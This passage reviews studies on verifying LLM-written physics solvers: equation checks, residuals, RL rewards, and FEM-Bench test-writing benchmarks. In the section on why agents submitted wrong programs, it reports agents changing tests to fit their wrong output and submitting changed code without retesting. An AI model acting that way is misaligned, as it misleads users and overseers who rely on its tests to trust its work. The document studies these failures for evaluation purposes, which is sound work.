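Another option for simulation setups is to check the equation in the input file before running the simulation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MOOSE, a finite-element package in which the user builds an equation by listing its terms. The paper's program reconstructs the equation from the file and compares its terms, boundary conditions, initial conditions, coefficients and time scheme with the intended ones. The score is the weighted share of these that match.

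They tested three language models on 220 cases, with an agent that repaired files using only error messages. For each model, 39% to 40% of all cases ran but scored below 0.85. When the agent received a list of mismatches instead of the error messages, that share fell to between 28% and 31%. A case counted as running if it showed no error in the first two seconds, so some may have failed later.

This check can find the wrong end temperature that the residual misses. It wouldn't find the 1% coefficient fault, because it allows coefficients to differ by up to 10%. Code can also score 0.85 with a serious fault if the faulty item has a small enough weight. Song and colleagues say that the score doesn't cover mesh quality, solver convergence or discretization error.

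### An audit of language models solving ordinary differential equations

Rushdi, in *When LLMs Solve ODEs* (2026), studied two checks that need no reference solution, using ordinary differential equations, which describe change in time alone. The six language models he tested appear to have produced the numbers themselves, without writing code, since he calls them "numerical reasoners". In *SciML Agents*, language models write code that uses established numerical methods. Rushdi's failure rates therefore wouldn't apply to solvers written by language models, but his two checks can be used on the output of both approaches.

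His conservation residual, R, measures the drift in a quantity that should stay constant. His step consistency, S, measures whether each part of the trajectory satisfies the differential equation, much as an equation residual does. He found three kinds of failure, which a mass on a spring can illustrate. Its position x and velocity v satisfy x′ = v and v′ = −x. If the mass starts at rest at x = 1, then x = cos t, and the energy (x² + v²)/2 stays at 0.5.

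- *Catastrophic divergence.* Euler's method with a time step of 0.1 multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every step, so after 100 steps it is 2.7 times too high. R detects this.
- *Trivial-invariant collapse.* A model returns x = 1 and v = 0 at every time. The energy is exactly right and R is zero, but v should be changing at a rate of −1, so S detects the fault.
- *Phase drift.* A model returns x = cos(1.05t) and v = −sin(1.05t). The energy is again constant, but by t = 30 the position is 0.996 when it should be 0.154. R misses this. S can detect it because x changes 5% faster than v allows.

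Within each model's results, S ranked the trajectories in nearly the same order as their true errors did, with a rank correlation between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 means identical orders). This helps in choosing among several answers from one model, but it doesn't establish how low S must be for an answer to be accurate enough. The starting point also needs a separate check, because x = 2 cos t and v = −2 sin t satisfy both equations exactly, whatever starting point the problem specifies.

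Rushdi also found that checking conserved quantities can lose its value when the prompt tells the model to preserve them. Some models then returned trajectories that preserved those quantities but described the wrong motion. With some models, repeating the same prompt changed the error by a factor of more than 1,000, so one accurate trajectory is poor evidence that the next will be accurate.

### Residuals for choosing a solver

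*AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) uses residuals to choose among solvers generated by a group of language-model agents. One agent proposes ten numerical schemes for a problem, another ranks them, and the system programs and runs the five ranked highest. Each program must calculate and return its own residual. If the exact solution is known, the system measures the relative error. Otherwise it uses the relative residual, ‖L(u) − f‖/‖f‖, where L(u) is the left-hand side of the equation and f is the right-hand side.

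Du and colleagues describe in detail how the system chose a program for a wave moving across a periodic square. The scheme initially ranked first had a residual of 0.00175, and a finite-difference program had blown up, with a residual of about 32,000. The system chose the scheme ranked third, which had a residual of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The residual check exposed the unstable program and corrected the initial ranking. But this equation has no source term, so a program that returned the same constant everywhere would have a residual of zero and be chosen. Du and colleagues mention validity checks on the residuals but don't describe a comparison with the initial state.

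The paper reports results for 24 equations. Nineteen have explicit exact solutions, and on 11 of these the relative error was below 10⁻⁵. Two solvers failed, with errors of 61% on the biharmonic equation, which has fourth derivatives, and 98% on a five-dimensional Helmholtz equation. Comparing with the exact solutions revealed these failures. The paper doesn't report the residuals for these two solvers, so we can't tell whether they would have revealed the failures too.

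For four equations, the residual is the only evidence of accuracy. Three of the residuals are between about 0.1% and 0.2%. The fourth, for the viscous Burgers equation, is 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. The solver is an ordinary finite-difference method, whose discretization error should be far larger than that on any practical grid. The program probably calculated the residual with the same difference formula it used in the solver, in which case the residual shows only that the program solved its algebraic equations.

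Du and colleagues also compare their system, AutoNumerics, with CodePDE and report geometric mean errors of 9 × 10⁻⁹ for AutoNumerics and 5 × 10⁻³ for CodePDE. The two systems probably did not face the same test. On advection, AutoNumerics has an error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but CodePDE's stored data differ from the exact solution by about 0.1%, so a solver could match those data to 13 digits only by reproducing their numerical errors. More likely, AutoNumerics was measured against a different reference, perhaps an exact solution. The paper also describes the reaction–diffusion and Navier–Stokes problems as two-dimensional, whereas CodePDE's are one-dimensional.

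*PDE-SHARP* (Fazliani and Udell, 2025) uses language models as judges to select, combine and revise generated solvers. The judges can receive the error against a reference solution, the equation residual, or no numerical feedback. The main results use the reference error, so they aren't evidence that residuals work as feedback. In those results, the system ran fewer than 13 solvers per problem on average, against more than 30 for the methods it was compared with, and reduced the error by a factor of about four.

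In its advection results, a residual would have been the better guide. The judges began with the exact formula, whose error stayed near 0.001. They then switched to a second-order finite-volume scheme, which scored better because PDEBench's makers had generated the stored data with a finite-volume method. With GPT-4o as the solver-writing model, the final error was 0.00061. This supports the earlier inference that the stored data contain an error of about 0.1%. Fazliani and Udell present the switch as a successful adaptation to the data, but for someone who wants to solve the advection equation, it replaced an exact solution with an approximate one. The exact formula has an equation residual of zero, so feedback based on a properly calculated residual would have favoured it.

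Residuals might also help explain CodePDE's reaction–diffusion scores, where several programs and an established package all differ from the stored data by about 22%. An evaluator could substitute both the stored data and a generated solution into the equation given in the prompt. If the stored data left a much larger residual, they probably came from a different problem. The output times would have to be close enough together to give an accurate time derivative.

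### Residuals in a training reward

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, include a residual in the reward for training solver-writing models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Their reward is a product of three factors:

reward = V × exp(−nRMSE/0.05) × exp(−D/2).

The reward's first factor, V, is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The second factor measures accuracy against a hidden reference solution. The third factor uses D, the difference between the sizes of the program's residual and the reference's residual, divided by the size of the reference's residual. Even the residual factor therefore depends on a reference.

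Comparing the two residuals allows for the error in calculating a residual from stored output. In one advection setting, the wave has speed 2 and the output times are 0.04 apart. For a wave of the form sin(2πx), a central difference between neighbouring output times makes the rate of change 4% too small, so even the exact solution leaves a residual. But a program whose residual is smaller than the reference's also loses reward. If its residual is zero, D is 1 and the factor is 0.61, the same as for a program with twice the reference's residual. The comparison also leaves out where the residual occurs.

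On the rod with h = 1/20, the solver with the coefficient 1.01 differs from a correct reference on the same grid by 0.99%, which gives an accuracy factor of 0.82. If the evaluator calculates the derivatives accurately, the residuals are 0.79% and 0.21% of the heating, and the residual factor is 0.24. Most of the penalty would therefore come from the residual. In the final evaluation, however, Cai and colleagues ignore the residual and count a program as successful if its nRMSE is at most 1%, so the faulty solver would just pass.

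By this measure, the training raised the single-attempt success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 0% to 68% on the eight equations used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without such training, succeeded 24% of the time.

The residual's contribution is less clear. In a separate comparison, the same model reached 58% when the reward was V alone and 71% when it also included accuracy. The full reward did no better, at 68%. On ten equations not used in training, success within eight attempts was 33% with V and accuracy, and 57% in the main results with the full reward. The residual may have helped there, but the runs behind these figures may have differed in other ways.

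The trained models' best programs for Darcy flow matched the reference exactly or to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The permeability varies irregularly in these problems, so the reference is itself a numerical solution with some discretization error. Such close agreement means the programs almost certainly solve the same grid equations as the reference and share that error. Before reinforcement learning, the models had trained on a collection of solvers covering 71 standard schemes. Cai and colleagues checked these solvers with self-convergence tests and, where possible, manufactured solutions, but the reward for newly generated programs includes neither test.

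## Can language models write tests that expose a wrong solver?

Some language models can write tests that distinguish a correct finite-element program from a few deliberately wrong ones. They are worse at catching their own mistakes. Even when agents could test their programs first, more than a quarter of the programs they submitted were wrong. The evidence comes from FEM-Bench, which has a second track for writing tests, and from a later study that extends it.

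### How FEM-Bench scores a test

In the test-writing track, the model receives a function's name, arguments and description, and the name and a short description of each test it has to write. For the beam task, one test has to check the matrix's symmetry, its rigid-body motions and its terms for stretching, twisting and bending. The description specifies what to check, and the model has to choose an example, work out the expected result and set a tolerance. It doesn't see the reference program's code or the wrong programs.

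The evaluator runs each test on the reference program, which the test must accept, and on one or more expected-failure implementations, which are deliberately wrong programs that the test must reject. Joint test success is the share of tests that do both. The table applies this rule to four possible tests of the heated rod, with two wrong programs from earlier examples.

| Test | Correct solver | Coefficient 1.01 | Heating halved | Success |
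|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures are symmetric | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| Middle within 1% of the exact value, h = 1/20 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| Middle within 0.1%, h = 1/20 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | No |
| Middle within 0.1%, h = 1/40 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |

The tolerance has to be larger than the correct program's discretization error and smaller than the effect of the fault. With h = 1/20, any tolerance between 0.21% and 0.79% would work.

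A set of tests can earn partial credit. If two of three tests succeed, the set scores 67%, even if the third rejects the correct program. A programmer who ran all three on correct code would look for a mistake that doesn't exist.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues wrote the expected-failure implementations by hand. They describe five kinds of fault:

- formula errors, such as the beam matrix with its two second moments swapped
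- sign or ordering errors, such as a cross product taken in the wrong order when converting between coordinate systems
- missing physics, such as terms left out of the geometric stiffness matrix, which describes how existing forces in a beam change its resistance to bending
- missing numerical checks, such as solving a system of equations without checking whether rounding errors could ruin the answer
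- trivially wrong output, such as a matrix of random numbers

### The 2025 results and the buckling tasks

The 2025 edition tested ten models once on each of 33 tasks. GPT-5 had the highest joint test success, 73.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 71.9% and Gemini 3 Pro with 71.6%. These three are too close to rank, because a single task accounts for three percentage points. Llama 4 Scout came last with 37.2%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 29 of the functions correctly, compared with 22 for GPT-5.

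No model wrote a successful test for any of the three buckling tasks, in which a program calculates the load that makes a compressed structure suddenly bend sideways. Yet nine of the ten models wrote a correct buckling function when they had all the helper functions.

Most of the tests behind these zeros probably failed because they rejected the correct program, rather than because they missed the planted faults. For one version of the task, one wrong program returns 0 for every output and the other returns 1. Comparing the result with Euler's formula for a column fixed at one end, P = π²EI/(4L²), would normally expose both.

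Discretization error is one way this could happen. If a test models the column with a single beam element, a correct program gives a load 0.75% above Euler's formula, so a test with a tolerance of 0.1% would reject it. With ten elements, the difference is less than one part in a million. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' own test for this task refines the mesh from 10 to 40 elements, requires the error to fall with each refinement and limits the final error to one part in a million. It resembles the convergence tests used in code verification, but no model wrote a working version of it.

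Another of their tests rotates the column and requires the buckling load to stay the same. The program that returns only zeros would pass this comparison, because its load is zero in every orientation. A model that left out the requirement of a positive load would have written a test that accepts a wrong program.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few tests of physics code during training. They also found that adding domain knowledge to the prompt helped models write buckling functions, but they didn't try this when asking models to write tests.

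### Seventeen harder tasks

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, extended FEM-Bench with 17 harder tasks. Their subjects include metals that stay deformed after the load is removed, rubber-like materials, thin plates, interfaces that can pull apart, and vibrating structures. As in the first edition, some tasks differ only in how much helper code they supply, so the 17 tasks contain 11 distinct problems.

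Fifteen models made five attempts at each task in each track, without running any code. The table gives the share of correct implementations and the joint test success.

| Model | Correct implementations | Joint test success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
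| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 42.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

OpenAI's three models wrote the best tests, although one of them, Luna, ranked only eleventh at writing implementations. Fable ranked first at implementations, but only about half of its tests succeeded. The two columns measure different things, so comparing a model's ranks is more informative than comparing its percentages. For example, Luna's scores of 74.3% on tests and 54.1% on implementations don't mean that testing is easier for it than programming.

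Fable's low score comes from a few kinds of task. It scored 100% on six tasks and zero on five, including all three versions of the plate-bending task. Yet it wrote a correct plate solver in all ten attempts where it had at least some of the helper code. Hamdi and colleagues report only how often tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong ones. It therefore isn't clear whether Fable's plate tests rejected the correct program or accepted a wrong one, which is usually the more dangerous error for a user.

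The score can also depend heavily on which tests the benchmark requires. Two tasks involve writing the same function for three-dimensional vibrations, one with helper code and one without. Fable's test score was zero with the helper code and 100% without it. The published percentages suggest that the version with helper code required five tests per attempt and the other required three, so the test-writing problems probably differed.

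Writing a test can be much easier than writing the program. One task is to implement the shape functions of the Specht triangle, a plate element. Only four of 75 implementations were correct, but seven models got perfect scores for the tests they wrote. A shape function must have known values at the element's corners, and a model can write a test for these without deriving the full formula.

### One success in three attempts, or three in three

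Hamdi and colleagues also gave six of the models tools for running and revising their programs. They used two agents. SimpleAgent can only run Python code and submit a program, while OpenHands can also browse the web, edit files and plan its work. They measured the results in two ways:

- Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.
- Pass³ estimates the chance that all three succeed.

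Suppose three of the five attempts at a task succeed. There are ten ways to choose three attempts from five. Every choice includes at least one success, because only two attempts failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten choices has three successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

Pass³ is 40% with four successes and 100% with five. One more failure can therefore lower a task's Pass³ by 60 points and the average over 17 tasks by 3.5 points, so small differences between systems may be due to a single run.

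| Model | One response: Pass@3 / Pass³ | SimpleAgent: Pass@3 / Pass³ | OpenHands: Pass@3 / Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 / 65.9 | 96.5 / 77.1 | 91.2 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 / 52.4 | 85.3 / 64.1 | 88.2 / 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 / 38.8 | 80.6 / 38.2 | 76.5 / 37.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 / 42.9 | 85.3 / 57.1 | 72.9 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 | 78.2 / 41.2 | 71.2 / 42.9 |
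| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 / 14.1 | 80.0 / 53.5 | 67.6 / 27.1 |

Running code helped DeepSeek V4 Flash most. With SimpleAgent, Luna became more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but no more likely to succeed in all three. Kimi did worse with OpenHands partly because it used up its token budget in all five attempts at one task that it had always solved in a single response.

Opus 5's Pass@3 of 96.5%, like CodePDE's best-of-32 scores, is useful only to someone who can pick out a correct program, and here that depends on how good the tests are.

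### Why agents submitted wrong programs

The six models made 1,020 attempts with the two agents and submitted 926 programs, of which 249 were wrong. In each of these 249 attempts, the agent had run some checks of its own. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six categories. An attempt can belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

- *Inadequate coverage* (73.1%). The tests leave out relevant shapes, loads, outputs or material states. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, and its program failed on a distorted mesh. The patch test uses irregular elements to catch mistakes like this.
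- *Generic consistency checks* (70.3%). The agent treats general properties as enough evidence that the numbers are right. GLM-5.2 relied on a symmetric stiffness matrix, correct rigid-body motion and a correct volume factor for a unit cube. Its solver also failed on the distorted mesh.
- *Errors shared by test and code* (28.5%). The program and the expected results rest on the same unchecked assumption. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in a metal-deformation task and used the same reading in its tests. The program passed them but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.
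- *Changing the test to fit the program* (12.0%). In another metal-deformation task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. The program then passed the agent's tests but failed three of five benchmark checks.
- *Changes after testing* (6.0%). After its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed the formula for permanent deformation and submitted the program without running them again. The new version gave a negative total for a quantity that can only grow.
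- *Ineffective assertions* (4.4%). The condition in the test is too loose to detect an important error. Luna allowed an absolute error larger than the expected displacement, so a program that returned zero would have passed. The beam described earlier bends by 0.032 mm, and a tolerance of 0.1 mm would have the same effect.

Inadequate coverage and generic checks need different remedies, although they occurred together in 55% of the runs. Testing a distorted mesh improves coverage, but if the test checks only that the matrix is symmetric, a matrix with wrong values can still pass.

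Some of the rarer problems are easy to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 runs with untested changes used SimpleAgent, which allows a submission if the most recent code ran without an error. SimpleAgent doesn't check that the submitted program is the one the agent tested, but software could compare the two automatically.

Adding more tests won't expose an error if their expected values rely on the same wrong assumption as the program. Suppose a metal has a stiffness of 200 GPa before it yields, and the task gives a hardening modulus of 20 GPa, defined as the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain. After yielding, the slope of stress against total strain is then 200 × 20/(200 + 20) = 18.2 GPa. An agent that uses 20 GPa for this slope makes the stress rise 10% too fast, and its program will still pass a hundred tests whose expected values were calculated the same way.

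A manufactured solution can have the same weakness. The solver-writing agent that Wan and colleagues describe generates its source terms with symbolic code. If an agent misread the rod's equation as −1.01u″ = f and derived the source for u = sin(πx) from that, its solver would converge to sin(πx) at second order and pass the order test while solving the wrong equation. The source, like an equation residual, has to come from the original problem statement.

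### How reliable are the categories?

Hamdi and colleagues developed the categories by reading more than 20 failed runs themselves and refining the definitions with trial judgments by language models. Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, then classified all 249 runs independently. They assigned identical sets of categories to 104 runs. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the other 145 and made the final decision, with instructions not to follow the majority automatically.

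The study measures agreement between judges with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.55 for ineffective assertions to 0.88 for changes after testing. It was 0.73 for shared errors, 0.67 for generic checks and 0.61 for inadequate coverage, where two judges agreed on about 83% of the runs, compared with 57% expected by chance.

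That is reasonable agreement, but it doesn't show how often the judges were right. People didn't classify the full set for comparison, and language models may misread a run in the same way. Astra's decisions also raised the share of every category. Shared errors, for example, rose from the three judges' average of 23.4% to a final figure of 28.5%. The broad ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages.

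The judges also had hindsight, because they saw the reference program and the inputs on which the submission had failed. A judge who knows that a program failed on a distorted mesh the agent never tried can easily call the agent's test coverage inadequate.

Hamdi and colleagues didn't classify the 677 successful runs, whose tests may have had similar gaps. The 73.1% figure therefore doesn't show how many failures better coverage would prevent. Estimating that would require comparing the tests in successful and failed runs on the same tasks.

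### A second agent as tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried giving the work to two agents, a coder and a tester. The tester received the task description and a compiled version of the program, so it could run the program but not read its source code. It wrote its own tests, kept them for later versions and sent the coder written feedback. Only the tester could approve a submission.

In one run on a rubber-like material, Fable was the coder and Astra the tester. Fable's first program reproduced a uniform deformation almost exactly, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, the program failed seven of its 15 tests. After Fable corrected one calculation, four still failed. Astra then ran a generic check, rigid translation, in which it moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an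 incorrect derivative of a shape function. The next version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's evaluation.

Pass³ was 88.8% with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the highest in the study, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. Claude Opus 5 working alone in SimpleAgent reached 77.1%.

This comparison is exploratory and doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate tester, because the models differ. Fable had reached 79.4% in single responses, without running any code. The whole gap between 77.1% and 88.8% comes from two tasks, a vibrating bar and one version of the separating-interface task. In single responses, Astra had solved the vibrating bar in all five attempts, and Fable had solved that version of the separating-interface task in all five. Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Astra and Fable alone in SimpleAgent with the same total budget, which would be a fairer test.

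The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Fifteen of these came from two tasks, the Specht shape functions and the plate solver without helper code.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The Specht task gives a reason to be cautious about joint test success. Fable and Astra both scored 100% on it in the test-writing track, so their tests accepted the reference program and rejected every planted fault. But as testers in the paired experiment, where the mistakes were ones a coding agent had actually made, they approved a wrong program in eight of ten runs. The tests weren't the same in the two settings, because the track specifies what each test should check, while the paired testers had to decide for themselves.

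Each test in FEM-Bench only has to reject a few wrong programs. A buckling test that rejects programs that return all zeros or all ones might still accept one that returns a load 10% too high. In Salari and Knupp's blind trials, one person also planted the mistakes by hand, but the trials used about 20 altered versions of a single code.

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) gave a language model a programming problem, a correct solution and its tests, and asked for a wrong version that would still pass. On HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the generated versions, respectively, passed the existing tests but failed a further check. The same method could produce faults for FEM-Bench that are harder to detect.

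Kiele builds on mutation testing, an established technique that makes many small changes to a program and counts how many of the altered versions the tests reject. Simple rules can generate the changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses this approach so that the faults don't depend on the model under test. It also notes that some altered programs still behave correctly. In a solver, tightening the stopping rule from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ might change only the last digits of the answer, and a good test shouldn't reject that. The paper adds that the faults aren't independent of one another. Ten sign errors that all make the solution blow up, for example, give little more evidence than one.

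Natural faults can be easier to catch than planted ones. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) compares five one-line faults planted in a correct solver with a faulty solver that a language model wrote. A check of the result's order of magnitude would have caught the natural fault but missed four of the five planted ones. The comparison includes only one model-written solver, but it suggests that a test set needs both kinds of fault. Hamdi and colleagues already have natural faults in the implementations that failed, and could run the model-written tests on them.

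The final verdict in both tracks still depends on a reference program. Some of the 677 successful programs may therefore have faults that the benchmark's inputs don't expose. If the reference program contained a mistake, a test that detected the mistake would get no credit, because the test would have rejected the program it was supposed to accept.
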